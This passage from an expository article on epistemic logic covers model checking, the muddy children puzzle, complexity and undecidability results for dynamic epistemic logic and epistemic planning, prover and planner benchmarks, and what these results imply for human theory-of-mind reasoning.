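- For C_G ψ, it finds the worlds where ψ is false, follows the links of G's members backwards from them, and writes "false" at every world it reaches in one or more steps.

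The mark for φ at the actual world is the answer. For each subformula, the program checks each world and each link about once, so the running time is on the order of the formula's length times the size of the model. Without stored marks, a program evaluating a formula such as K_a K_b K_a p would have to follow the links afresh each time. It could then visit the same world repeatedly, and its running time could grow exponentially with the nesting depth of the formula.

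### Three muddy children

Of three children, Ann and Bob have mud on their foreheads and Carol does not. Each child sees the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy. He then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy, and they all answer truthfully at the same time.

We write each world as three digits, for Ann, Bob and Carol in that order, where 1 means muddy. There are eight worlds, and the actual one is 110. Ann cannot tell apart two worlds that differ only in the first digit. The same is true of Bob for the second digit and Carol for the third.

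All three children can already see mud, so the father seems to tell them nothing. Let s be the formula m_a ∨ m_b ∨ m_c, "someone is muddy". Before he speaks, the algorithm gives these marks:

| World | s | K_b s | K_a K_b s | K_c K_a K_b s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | false | false | false | false |
| 100 | true | true | false | false |
| 010 | true | false | false | false |
| 110 | true | true | false | false |
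| 001 | true | true | true | false |
| 101 | true | true | true | false |
| 011 | true | true | true | false |
| 111 | true | true | true | false |

Each column is computed from the one before it. For example, K_a K_b s is false at 110 because Ann cannot rule out 010, where Bob sees no mud and so K_b s is false. The formula in the last column is false in every world, even the one where all three are muddy. The father's statement makes s common knowledge, which it was not before.

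His statement is a public announcement, so it deletes the world where it is false, 000. The program then labels the remaining worlds again. Ann now knows that she is muddy only at 100, Bob only at 010 and Carol only at 001. At 110 nobody knows, so everybody answers "no", which deletes 100, 010 and 001 and leaves 110, 101, 011 and 111. At 110 Ann can now rule out 010 and Bob can rule out 100, so both answer "yes" to the second question. Carol still cannot tell 110 from 111, but she learns from their answers that she is clean, because at 111 nobody would have known yet. In general, if k children are muddy, they answer "yes" to the k-th question.

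Model checking still takes polynomial time with public announcements, because they never add worlds and the program needs to evaluate each part of a formula in only one of the reduced models.

But with n children there are 2^n worlds. For 30 children that is 1,073,741,824 worlds, although the story is hardly longer than it is for three. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the model, but the model can be exponentially larger than the story's written description.

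### Describing a model without listing its worlds

*Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (Su, Sattar and colleagues, 2014) describes models by what each agent can observe. A "knowledge structure" consists of a list V of facts, a propositional formula θ, and a list O_i of the facts each agent i observes. The worlds are the assignments of true and false to V that satisfy θ, and agent i cannot tell two worlds apart if they agree on O_i. For the muddy children, θ is empty and O_i contains every fact except m_i. With 30 children, the lists O_i have 870 entries in all.

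If the same facts hold in two worlds, we need an extra fact to tell them apart. In the coin story with the secret peek, let r mean that Bob has seen heads. V is {p, r}, θ is r → p, Ann observes p and Bob observes r. The three assignments that satisfy θ are the worlds h, h′ and t. Su and colleagues prove that every finite S5_n model has such a description if we add facts that number each agent's cells, though θ may be long.

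Knowledge in these models is a quantifier over what the agent does not observe:

K_i α is equivalent to ∀(V − O_i)(θ → α).

In the peeking example, K_b p becomes ∀p((r → p) → p), which simplifies to r. So Bob knows that the coin shows heads exactly when he has seen it. In another example, Alice sends Bob a message that he may acknowledge. "Alice knows that Bob received the message" simplifies to "Alice received the acknowledgement", so the acknowledgement is her only way of finding out in this situation.

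Replacing every K_i in this way turns the formula into a quantified Boolean formula that is only polynomially longer, so checking it takes polynomial memory. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because we can reduce the evaluation of quantified Boolean formulas to it. In the muddy children's structure, before the father speaks, child i observes every fact except m_i, so K_i is exactly ∀m_i and M_i is ∃m_i. The quantified formula ∀m₁ ∃m₂ ∀m₃ β is then the epistemic formula K₁ M₂ K₃ β, which we can check at any world. Model checking is therefore PSPACE-complete when we describe models by observations.

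This argument uses one agent per variable. Su and colleagues give a proof for two agents that uses two copies of every variable and a counter for the moves. Each agent observes a different copy, so each step changes a single value. Their theorem is right, but the formula they print does not work, because it repeats K₁ M₂ without limiting which worlds count. By the truth axiom, K₁ M₂ K₁ M₂ φ implies M₂ φ, so agent 2 would have to consider the end of the game possible at the start, and their θ rules that out for any game longer than two moves.

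The idea can be repaired. For each variable, take facts x_i, y_i and t_i. Let θ require that at most one t_i is true, and that x_i and y_i agree unless t_i is true. Ann observes all the x's and Bob all the y's. Write "rest" for the formula that no t_i is true, and translate

- ∀x_i ψ as K_a(t_i → K_b(rest → ψ)),
- ∃x_i ψ as M_a(t_i ∧ M_b(rest ∧ ψ)).

At a rest world, the two copies of each variable, x_i and y_i, have the same value. Ann's step to a world with t_i preserves every x but lets y_i change. Bob's step back to rest preserves every y, so it copies the new value into x_i. Each pair of steps therefore changes at most one variable, and the translation is true at a rest world exactly when the quantified formula is true.

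Without M, and with negation only on facts, all the quantifiers are universal. We can then rename the variables so that they don't clash, drop the quantifiers, and do the check with an ordinary propositional solver. Su and colleagues prove that this case is co-NP-complete and use it for security protocols. In the Needham–Schroeder protocol, A and B prove their identities by exchanging newly generated random numbers, and B should end up knowing that A knows that B's number is fresh. The original 1978 protocol fails this test because one message lacks B's name, so A may think it came from somebody else, but the version that includes the name passes.

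Practical model checkers also work from compact descriptions. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies systems whose agents observe some variables and also act. Checking what a group can force in one step takes polynomial time if the input lists every state, and is PSPACE-complete if the input is compact. If the group's strategy has to succeed from every state its members consider possible, the compact version is harder still. It is then complete for P^NEXP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine that answers any NEXPTIME question in one step.

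When agents remember everything they have observed, the possible worlds are the system's possible histories, so even a fully listed system describes them compactly. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) proves that the memory needed depends on how often nested knowledge operators switch between agents. For formulas about one agent's knowledge, polynomial memory is enough. K_b K_a p has one switch, and formulas with one switch can need exponential memory. Each further switch adds another exponential. With no limit on the switches, the problem is non-elementary, which means no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the memory needed.

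### When information changes

A public announcement reaches everybody, but when Ann looked at the coin, she learned something that Bob did not. Dynamic epistemic logic represents such an occurrence by an event model, which consists of a set of events, each with a precondition, and a relation for each agent that links the events the agent cannot tell apart. Before Ann looks, neither she nor Bob can tell h from t. When she looks, there are two possible events, "Ann sees heads" with precondition p and "Ann sees tails" with precondition ¬p, and only Ann can tell them apart. Each world in the updated model is a pair of an old world and an event whose precondition holds in that world. An agent cannot tell two pairs apart if it can distinguish neither their worlds nor their events. The result here is the two-world coin model.

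Events may also change facts. And an update can mark either one event as the real one ("single-pointed") or several candidates ("multi-pointed"). De Haan and van de Pol (2018), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, worked out how these choices affect model checking in S5, where the starting model lists all its worlds:

| Agents | Real event | Events change facts | Complexity |
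|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | No | Polynomial time |
| One | One | Yes | At least as hard as polynomial time with a propositional solver as subroutine |
| One | Several candidates | Yes or no | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more | One, or several candidates | Yes or no | PSPACE-complete |

In the easy case, only the worlds in the agent's current cell matter, and worlds with the same facts can be merged. An update can then only delete worlds, so the model never grows.

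With several candidate events, updates can act as quantifiers. Let the agent's cell contain one world where every fact is false and, for each variable x_i, one world where only x_i is true. M x_i stands for "x_i is true". The update for x_i has two unconnected candidate events, one that keeps every world and one that removes the world for x_i. A box in front of the update requires the formula to hold whichever candidate occurs, which gives ∀x_i, and a diamond requires it to hold for at least one candidate, which gives ∃x_i. With n variables, the cell never has more than n + 1 worlds, so the difficulty comes entirely from the choice of events.

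With two agents and one real event per update, the hardness comes from the size of the model. An update with two events that can both happen in every world doubles the number of worlds, so n updates can multiply it by 2^n. The list of updates is then another compact description of a large model, and an ordinary epistemic formula can encode the quantifier game in that model. De Haan and van de Pol prove hardness even with three facts and with updates no more complicated than Ann's look, in which one agent learns which of two formulas is true and the other learns only that this has happened.

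### Planning what others will know

So far the updates were given, but in epistemic planning we have to find them. The input is a model, a finite set of actions (event models) and a goal formula, and the question is whether some sequence of the actions makes the goal true. The goal can require that an agent not know something. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Alice and Betty each hold three cards from a pack of seven and Eve holds the last. The goal is for Alice and Betty to learn each other's cards through announcements that Eve also hears, without Eve learning any of their cards, and there is a sequence of announcements that achieves this.

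In general, no algorithm can decide whether a plan exists. Plans can be arbitrarily long, and since actions can enlarge the model, the model can serve as unlimited memory. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) shows that the problem is undecidable even when actions change no facts and their preconditions have modal depth at most one.

The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. We have a set of blocks, each with one string of digits on top and one below, and may use each block as often as we like. The problem is to decide whether we can put blocks in a row so that the top and the bottom read the same. With the blocks 0 over 01 and 10 over 0, we can, because the first followed by the second gives 010 on both lines.

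The model stores the two lines as two chains of worlds that start from a common root, with one digit per world. The actions are of three kinds:

- For every block there is an action that adds its digits to both chains. Each chain ends in a loop of worlds marked 0 and 1, which can follow one another without end. The action contains a chain of events that require the block's digits in order. Pairing these events with the worlds in the loop produces new worlds with those digits, followed by the loop again.
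- One action removes the loops, after which no more blocks can be added.
- "Remove 0" and "remove 1" delete the last world of both chains if it has the right digit. Otherwise they leave a mark of failure that no later action can erase.

The goal is met when at least one block has been added, both chains are empty, and there is no mark of failure. For the two blocks above, one plan is to add the first, add the second, remove the loops, and then remove 0, 1, and 0 in that order. A plan exists exactly when the blocks have a matching row, so an algorithm for planning would also solve Post's problem.

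This version of the proof is for K₁, and Achilleos adapts it to two or more agents in any of the standard logics, including S5. For one agent, the complexity depends on negative introspection, as it does for satisfiability. Without it, planning with these actions is undecidable in K₁, T₁ and S4₁. With it, planning is NP-complete, because an action can only delete worlds from the agent's cell, so a plan never needs more steps than there are worlds at the start.

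Several restrictions make the problem decidable for any number of agents. One is a maximum plan length. Another is that no two events in an action may have compatible preconditions, so each world has at most one successor and the model cannot grow. A third allows only propositional preconditions and changes of fact, so whether an event can happen never depends on what anybody knows. The problem can still take a lot of computation under the third restriction. *Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (Fabiano, 2019) lists it as solvable in exponential memory if the actions change no facts, and as non-elementary if they do.

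Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, restrict the logic instead. They add to S5_n the commutativity axiom

K_i K_j φ → K_j K_i φ,

and accept a plan only if every model along the way satisfies it. The axiom lets us reorder the steps on any path between worlds. Steps by the same agent then come together and collapse into one, so every reachable world is at most one step per agent away. With two agents, K_a K_b φ already amounts to common knowledge of φ. The models have bounded size, so there are only finitely many to search.

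Burigana and colleagues recommend the axiom for cooperative agents who can see one another act. It rules out the secret peek, after which Bob knows that Ann knows the coin shows heads, but Ann does not know that Bob knows it shows heads. The axiom can also fail after a fully public announcement. After the father has spoken, in the world where only Ann is muddy, Ann knows that Bob knows she is muddy, since he can see her. But Bob does not know that Ann knows she is muddy, because as far as he can tell, he might be muddy too, in which case she would be unsure. The axiom would therefore exclude a plan in which the father speaks to the three children.

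Under a weaker axiom, the order of the agents stops mattering only once the pair K_i K_j has been repeated some fixed number of times, at least twice. Planning under this axiom is still decidable with two agents but undecidable with three or more.

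## How do programs perform on actual formulas?

Undecidability and PSPACE-completeness concern the hardest inputs a program could receive. To measure how long good programs take on inputs that arise in practice, researchers run provers (programs that decide satisfiability) and planners on collections of test problems.

### Five kinds of prover

Most provers use one of five methods:

- A tableau prover, such as Spartacus, searches for a model world by world, much like the procedure in the memory proof.
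- A resolution prover, such as K_SP, splits the formula into clauses and combines them into new ones until it reaches a contradiction or nothing new follows.
- A translation to propositional logic introduces a separate variable for each fact at each possible world and runs a propositional solver on the result.
- An abstraction-refinement prover, such as CegarBOX, runs a propositional solver that treats K- and M-formulas as plain facts, and adds a clause whenever the solver's answer turns out to be impossible.
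- A translation to QBF rewrites the formula with quantifiers and runs a QBF solver on the result.

Take this formula in K_1 as an example of abstraction and refinement:

K(p → q) ∧ K p ∧ (M ¬q ∨ M r).

CegarBOX starts by treating the four modal parts as unrelated facts. Suppose the propositional solver makes M ¬q true and M r false. The witness for M ¬q would have to satisfy p → q, p and ¬q, which is impossible. CegarBOX therefore adds a clause that prevents K(p → q), K p and M ¬q from all being true, and runs the solver again. This time M r has to be true. Its witness can satisfy p → q, p and r, so the formula is satisfiable.

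The new clause mentions only the formulas that caused the conflict, and CegarBOX keeps it for every other world at the same position in the tree. The polynomial-memory procedure erases its working, so it could repeat the same mistake at exponentially many worlds. CegarBOX avoids this repetition, but its stored clauses can take more than polynomial memory.

### When the model is too large to build

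*Modal CEGAR-tableaux with RECAR and resolution-based SAT-shortcuts* (Goré and Kikkert, 2026) compares K_SP with CEGARBox++, a new version of CegarBOX. One of its test sets, MQBF, consists of random quantified Boolean formulas translated into K, 617 of them satisfiable and 399 unsatisfiable. CEGARBox++ solved all the unsatisfiable formulas but ran out of time on many satisfiable ones, while K_SP did the reverse.

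On the satisfiable formulas, CEGARBox++ added few clauses and spent most of its time building an enormous model. K_SP never builds a model and can report "satisfiable" as soon as it can derive no new clauses.

Goré and Kikkert then ran K_SP and CEGARBox++ side by side. K_SP works upwards from the deepest level of nesting. When it finishes a level, it passes CEGARBox++ every clause that the deeper levels impose on that level. CEGARBox++ then needs only a propositional check for any world on that level and can skip everything below it. The combination solved all but one of the MQBF formulas, and it solved some satisfiable ones about 100 times faster than K_SP alone. Running both programs doubles the computing power used, which cannot account for a hundredfold gain.

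The combination did worse than CEGARBox++ on another set, LWB, which contains some huge formulas. K_SP splits formulas into about twice as many clauses, which slows the combined program down. Goré and Kikkert also tried to make the models smaller by using one world as the witness for several M-formulas. This was slower than plain CEGARBox++, probably because the search for a small model is wasted when there is none.

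### A QBF solver against modal provers

Earlier attempts to solve modal formulas with QBF solvers had gone badly, but those solvers lacked conflict-driven clause learning. Hassan and Sattler repeated the experiment with DepQBF, which has it. They ran DepQBF on their translations of K_1 formulas, and CegarBOX and Spartacus on the originals.

Hassan and Sattler used four test sets. The first consists of 382 files of LWB formulas, each up to 1.2 megabytes, from families that can be extended to any size. The second contains 1,000 random formulas of depth one or two. For each of the last two, they generated 450 random formulas with five facts and 5 to 150 clauses per fact.

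| Test set | Time limit | DepQBF solved | CegarBOX solved | Spartacus solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWB, 382 formulas | 10 seconds | 283 | 294 | fewer than either |
| Random, depth 1–2, 1,000 formulas | 10 seconds | 906 | 888 | far fewer than either |
| Random, depth 3, 450 formulas | 30 seconds | 450 | 400 | 282 |
| Random, depth 5, 450 formulas | 30 seconds | 450 | 178 | 374 |

DepQBF's advantage on the deeper random formulas is large. It solved all but two of those 900 formulas in about three seconds or less.

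The programs solved similar numbers of formulas in the first two sets, but they often failed on different ones. DepQBF solved all 53 unsatisfiable formulas in one LWB family in under 0.2 seconds each, while CegarBOX ran out of time on 26 of them. In another family, CegarBOX solved all 14 satisfiable formulas within 0.3 seconds, but DepQBF solved only four. Of DepQBF's 94 failures on the shallow random formulas, 69 came from a single group of depth one, with no facts outside the modal operators. Almost all the difficulty in that group is propositional, which suits CegarBOX because it relies on a propositional solver.

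Clause learning seems essential to DepQBF's success. When Hassan and Sattler switched it off, DepQBF ran out of time on many formulas it had solved in under a second. By contrast, reducing the number of quantifier blocks made only a slight difference on average.

The times for DepQBF leave out the translation. Hassan and Sattler wanted to compare the solvers, and their translator handles large formulas poorly, so they dropped most of the LWB set, in which some files exceed 80 megabytes. The results are therefore good evidence for the solving method, but anyone starting from a modal formula also has to wait for the translation. The experiment did not include K_SP or its combination with CEGARBox++.

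### One agent, and mostly K

All of these test formulas are in K with one agent, although both methods extend to K_n. One reason, according to Hassan and Sattler, is that benchmark formulas are harder with a single modality. This makes sense for K_n because Ann's knowledge restricts only the worlds she considers possible, so fewer formulas interact when we divide the same operators among several agents.

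In S5, by contrast, adding a second agent makes the problem harder, because one agent's knowledge can differ between worlds that another agent can't tell apart. None of the K_1 formulas tests how a prover handles this, so good results on K_1 are weak evidence of how it will perform on S5_2.

There are also dedicated S5 solvers, but the ones in *Modal Logic S5 Satisfiability in Answer Set Programming* (2021) handle only a single agent. They can take advantage of the small models of S5_1. For example, a formula with 100 knowledge operators and 50 facts needs at most 101 worlds, so 5,050 propositional variables can describe the facts at every world. The resulting propositional formulas are still often large and hard to process. The paper's own solver, S5py, instead uses answer set programming, a rule-based language with its own solvers, to get a more compact description. With two agents, the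 models can be far too large for this approach.

### Planning with beliefs as plain facts

For several agents, more test results exist on epistemic planning problems. *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2021) translates such problems into classical planning, which has only true-or-false variables and actions that change them. It describes each situation by a PEKB, a set of belief chains without "or", and limits the length of the chains. Each possible chain then becomes one variable.

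The classical planner has no rules for belief, so the translation has to build them into the actions. Suppose someone announces p in a room with Bob. The translated action makes K_b p true. It also makes M_b p true, since beliefs are consistent, and makes K_b ¬p and M_b ¬p false. If Carol is there too, further effects update what she believes about Bob's beliefs.

In one test, agents walk along a corridor and announce a secret, truthfully or not, to people in the same room and adjacent rooms. All the plans found had eight steps, so the differences in running time come from the number of agents and how deeply beliefs are nested.

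| Agents | Depth | Variables | Translation, seconds | Planning, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 70 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 3 | 558 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 3 | 2,262 | 4.64 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 3 | 5,950 | 15.65 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 55.69 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 222,262 | 1,776.10 | out of memory |
| 7 | 5 | not reached | out of memory | not reached |

We can work out where these numbers of variables come from. A chain ends in the secret or its negation, and each operator in front of it can be K or M for any of the n agents. The number of chains of length k is therefore 2 · (2n)^k. With 40 variables for everything else, the total for depth d is

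40 + 2 · (1 + 2n + (2n)² + … + (2n)^d),

which matches every count in the table. For seven agents at depth five it gives about 1.16 million variables, and there the translation itself ran out of memory. The total grows exponentially with depth, but for a fixed depth it grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

A second test, Grapevine, has agents who move between rooms and share secrets that only agents in the same room can hear. With four agents, going from depth one to depth two raised the total time from about one second to about 15 seconds. With eight agents, the total time rose from six or seven seconds to more than nine minutes.

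Long plans cause much less trouble. In a simulated search for survivors, the program took about nine seconds in all to find a 73-step plan for four agents. Muise and colleagues add that most of the interesting uses they have found need only depth one or two, where the translation is still manageable.

### Planning with full possible-worlds models

EFP 2.0 keeps a complete possible-worlds model of each situation, so it can handle statements containing "or". Muise and colleagues compared it with their own planner on Grapevine problems with four agents and a one-hour time limit. They could not use their other main tests because EFP 2.0 could not represent how false beliefs spread in them.

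| Depth | Conditions in the goal | Translation to classical planning, seconds | EFP 2.0, seconds | EFP 2.0 after removing irrelevant facts, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.46 | 39.40 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.47 | 2,698.30 | 100.22 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.46 | over an hour | not given |
| 2 | 2 | 9.28 | 48.43 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 4 | 9.26 | 3,413.02 | 14.37 |
| 2 | 8 | 9.76 | over an hour | not given |

The translation easily outperforms EFP 2.0 on the original problems. But increasing the depth from one to two made the translation about 20 times slower, while slowing EFP 2.0 by only about a quarter. EFP 2.0 slows down when the goal requires a longer plan, because there are more sequences of actions to try. With irrelevant facts removed by hand, EFP 2.0 was ten times faster than the translation on the easiest depth-two problem. EFP 2.0 ran out of memory on the Grapevine problems with eight agents.

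Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, tried to shorten the search in deep, a reimplementation of the planner EFP. They trained a neural network to estimate how many actions separate a possible-worlds model from the goal. The planner uses these estimates to explore the most promising models first, whereas breadth-first search tries all shorter plans before longer ones.

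The trained version solved 59 of 66 new problems within a limit of 600 seconds, and breadth-first search solved 61. On problems that both solved, a typical search examined 64 situations with the network and 242 with breadth-first search, but the times were about the same, at 1.0 and 0.9 seconds. In a separate test, a network trained on two kinds of problem solved 64 of 75 problems across all kinds, compared with 62 for the best of four hand-designed estimates.

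The network's estimates are informative, but they have not yet made the planner faster or helped it solve more problems than breadth-first search. Briglia and colleagues attribute the slow running time to evaluating situations one at a time, which better engineering could fix.

An unsolved planning problem is also harder to interpret than an unsolved formula. A correct prover for K always reaches an answer if it has enough time and memory, but epistemic planning is undecidable in general, so a planner may run forever when no plan exists.

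### Test problems and worst cases

Researchers generated the K test sets from formula families, random clauses or quantified Boolean formulas. None of the test formulas describes what real agents knew about one another. Which program performs best can also depend on the formulas chosen. CegarBOX clearly beat Spartacus on the shallow random formulas but lost to it just as clearly at depth five.

A timeout is weak evidence that a formula is hard, because another method may solve it at once. DepQBF did this with the 26 formulas that CegarBOX could not solve. A formula's size is also an unreliable guide to its difficulty. Hassan and Sattler think many of the largest LWB formulas are probably easy, because both CegarBOX and DepQBF failed on so many of the small ones.

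Fast results don't conflict with PSPACE-completeness either. If P differs from PSPACE, every correct prover exceeds any given polynomial time bound on infinitely many formulas. We can't tell from the theorem how long the shortest of these formulas is, or how often they occur in practice. A prover could solve every formula in a test set within a second and still need exponential time on longer formulas of the same kind.

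## What does the result show about agents who reason about each other's knowledge?

People constantly work out what others know, in conversation, in traffic and at cards. Yet the complexity results seem to support an argument that nobody can do it:

1. To reason about what others know is to decide what follows from a description of who knows what.
2. With two or more agents, that problem is PSPACE-complete.
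3. P differs from PSPACE, so no algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time.
4. An agent must be able to answer every question of this kind correctly, however long and deeply nested it is.
5. No real agent can carry out a computation that takes more than polynomial time.

People evidently can reason about what others know, so an argument from PSPACE-completeness to the conclusion that no real agent can do this must contain a mistake. The PSPACE-completeness is the only part of the argument that is a theorem, so the mistake must be in another part.

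### P and PSPACE

Nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE. For decades, the best general lower bounds on the time needed for problems solvable in linear memory were about n log n steps. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, raised this to nearly n² with the simulation mentioned earlier, which reproduces a t-step computation using memory on the order of √(t log t). The previous memory bound, from 1975, was t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the new memory bound is about 6 million and the old one about 25 billion.

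The proof cuts the computation into blocks of b steps. The outcome of each block depends only on what a few earlier blocks left in memory, and their outcomes depend on still earlier blocks. This gives a tree of about t/b levels with about b bits at each node. The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores b bits for every level, or about t bits in total, which saves no space. In 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz found a method that needs only about b bits in total, plus about log b bits for each level. A larger b increases the first amount but reduces the total for the levels, and the two balance when b is near √(t log t).

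To separate P from PSPACE, we would have to lower the exponent from ½ to any ε above 0. If P equaled PSPACE, then for some fixed k, every problem solvable in linear memory could be solved in about n^k steps. If memory t^ε were always enough for t steps, we could choose ε = 1/(2k) and solve all these problems in memory √n, which is impossible because machines with more memory can solve more problems. With the exponent at ½, the same reasoning only excludes k below 2.

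Applying the method again inside each block would require more than computing the block's outcome, because Cook and Mertz's method evaluates a polynomial that extends the block's function to other numbers. Nobody knows how to do this in little memory, and Williams thinks it will be difficult.

The new bound has no direct consequence for epistemic logic. It is still open whether deciding quantified Boolean formulas takes more than linear time. The translation into S5_2 can also square a formula's length, so even a quadratic lower bound for quantified Boolean formulas would give only a linear one for S5_2. When agents reason about common knowledge, however, satisfiability provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

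### Hard questions and ordinary ones

In the 1985 paper that announced their theorem, Halpern and Moses say that neither programs nor people can run exponential-time procedures. But they caution that these are worst-case bounds and that the formulas of interest tend to be easier. The tests of provers used artificial formulas, so we cannot tell from them whether Halpern and Moses are right.

How fast the running time grows also matters only when the input is long enough. For example, a procedure that takes 2^n steps is faster than one that takes n^10 steps for every n from 2 to 58. Many everyday questions are very short, such as "Does Bob know that Ann knows when the meeting is?", which has a modal depth of two.

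People who design programs have more reason to worry, because a program may have to answer unforeseen questions in time. Lakemeyer and Lespérance give PSPACE-completeness as their reason for restricting what a program can store about others' beliefs. This is compatible with Halpern and Moses's view, because a worst-case bound may be a poor guide to how hard the next question will be and still rule out a guarantee that the program will answer every question in time.

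Deep nesting can arise naturally, for example in games. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe a game in which Ann can stop at once and get 1, or let Bob move. Bob can stop, in which case both get 2, or return the move to Ann. She then chooses between getting 4 and getting 3, and if she takes the 4, Bob gets 1. Ann should let Bob move, because he will stop. To justify this, we need to assume that Ann knows that Bob knows that she is rational, and longer games require deeper nesting. But Ann can find her move without such a formula by starting from the end of the game and comparing two payoffs at each turn.

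In another example, two generals will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by a messenger who may be caught. General 1 sends word of an attack at dawn, general 2 acknowledges it, general 1 acknowledges that, and so on. Each message that arrives adds a level of knowledge. After the first, general 2 knows of the plan, and after the second, general 1 knows that general 2 knows. *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates* (Bolander and Lequen, 2022) models this as a line of worlds that grows by one world with each delivery. After 100 deliveries, the generals' knowledge of the plan is nested 100 deep, but the model has only 102 worlds, and a program can check this nested claim almost instantly.

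So deep nesting doesn't always make a question hard, and satisfiability in S5_n is still NP-complete when the depth is limited to two.

### Answers that are good enough

An agent that may sometimes answer "don't know" has a much easier task. Lakemeyer and Lespérance give the example of Bob, who has forgotten which client to call but knows that his secretary Alice knows. He doesn't need to work out everything that follows from his information, because he can ask her. They also imagine agents that recommend films to one another. If agent 1 considers it possible that agent 2 believes that agent 3 likes a film, agent 1 can ask agent 2. In such cases, an agent that misses a conclusion only has to ask one more question.

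A missed inference does more harm when the goal is to keep someone from knowing something. Suppose that, in the earlier card problem, a program tests whether Eve can work out one of the other players' cards and returns "don't know". That answer is no evidence that the card is safe, because the program may have missed an inference that Eve will make.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) describes a similar trade-off for artificial agents that make ethical decisions, using a salad bar as an example. With 30 ingredients there are more than a billion possible salads, so someone who imagines one per second needs about 34 years to find the best, but can find a good one quickly. A salad can be good enough because it is nearly as good as the best one, but a conclusion either follows or does not. For entailment, "good enough" has to mean something else, such as that every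 "yes" is correct, or that mistakes are rare on the questions that come up in practice.

### Following events in a model

The argument also depends on the agent starting from a description. An agent that already has a full model of the situation can answer any question about it in polynomial time. But people usually have to update their model as things happen, and de Haan and van de Pol show that model checking can become PSPACE-complete when it includes a list of updates.

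In *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) model "theory of mind", the human capacity to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people, as a decision problem. The input is a starting model, a sequence of event models and a statement, and the question is whether the statement is true after the events.

Their example is a standard test for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The event model has two events, one in which the marble moves without Sally noticing and one in which it stays where it is. The first event happens, but Sally considers only the second possible. In the actual world of the updated model, the marble is in the box, but in the only world Sally considers possible, it is in the basket. The statement "Sally believes that the marble is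 in the basket" is therefore true, and an observer can predict where she will look.

Van de Pol and her co-authors prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete in general. People have limited time and memory, so according to the tractable cognition thesis, a theory that describes a human capacity as an intractable problem can't be right as it stands. Under a strict version of the thesis, the problem must be solvable in polynomial time. Van de Pol and her co-authors prefer van Rooij's looser version, which also allows problems that are hard in general but easy when some feature of the input is small.

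They illustrate the looser version with the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for a short round trip through a set of cities. The problem is NP-hard in general, but it is trivial if the cities lie on a circle and still fairly easy if only a few lie inside it. So an intractable theory may be nearly right but too general, and the task is to find which feature of real situations keeps the problem manageable.

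Van de Pol and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for one agent and a question of depth one, so deeply nested beliefs, such as "you believe that I believe that you believe", are not needed to make it hard. The proof encodes a propositional formula with m variables, written as a series of clauses that must all be true. Each of the first m updates makes two copies of every world, one with the next variable true and one with it false, which produces a world for every assignment. Each further update tests one clause, and a single fact z records whether all the clauses so far have been true. The question is whether the agent considers z possible, and the answer is yes exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

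They studied seven features: the numbers of agents, facts and updates, the number of events in an update, the length of the events' preconditions, and the length and depth of the question. The only tractable case they found requires both few updates and few events in each. With u updates of at most e events, the number of worlds grows by a factor of at most e^u. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016), an earlier version of this work, points out that formalised false-belief tasks have used at most four events per update. Three such updates multiply the number of worlds by at most 64, but twenty could multiply it by up to about a trillion. Experiments are needed to find out whether people face few updates and few events in real life, since laboratory tasks may be simpler than ordinary situations.

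On this evidence, van de Pol and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from reasoning about change in general, not from anything specific to reasoning about other minds.

### How deeply do people nest beliefs?

Deeper nesting is nonetheless harder for people. In *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, Valle, Massaro and colleagues (2015) tested 47 young adolescents, 43 older adolescents and 20 young adults. They measured how well participants recognised a character's mental state and how well they used it to predict the character's behaviour. One test had five levels of nesting, and a new false-belief task had three. Participants understood the third, fourth and fifth levels less well than the first two.

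Other studies found a marked drop only from the fourth level on. But O'Grady and co-authors reported in 2015 that people could follow at least seven levels, so the limit seems to depend a good deal on the task.

The depth of nesting may matter more than the total number of nested attitudes. *The recursive grammar of mental time travel* gives the example of expecting to regret correcting a friend, for fear that she will wrongly believe you think she knows little about the subject. This thought has six levels if you count every attitude and imagined time, but they form two separate chains of three. It seems much easier to follow than a single chain of six would be, although this is an observation about one example and not a measurement.

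A problem can be tractable and still overload a person's working memory, so people's difficulty with deeply nested beliefs would not contradict the finding that depth is not the source of intractability. Valle and colleagues found that working memory was correlated with overall performance on tasks involving nested beliefs.

Depth may still affect the complexity. Bolander and Lequen distinguish the depth of the question from the depth of the reasoning required to answer it. Whether an event can happen may depend on a precondition about what one agent knows about another's knowledge. If preconditions have length at most c, then answering a question of depth o after u updates may require distinctions up to depth o + uc. With five updates and preconditions of length three, a question of depth one could require distinctions at depth 16.

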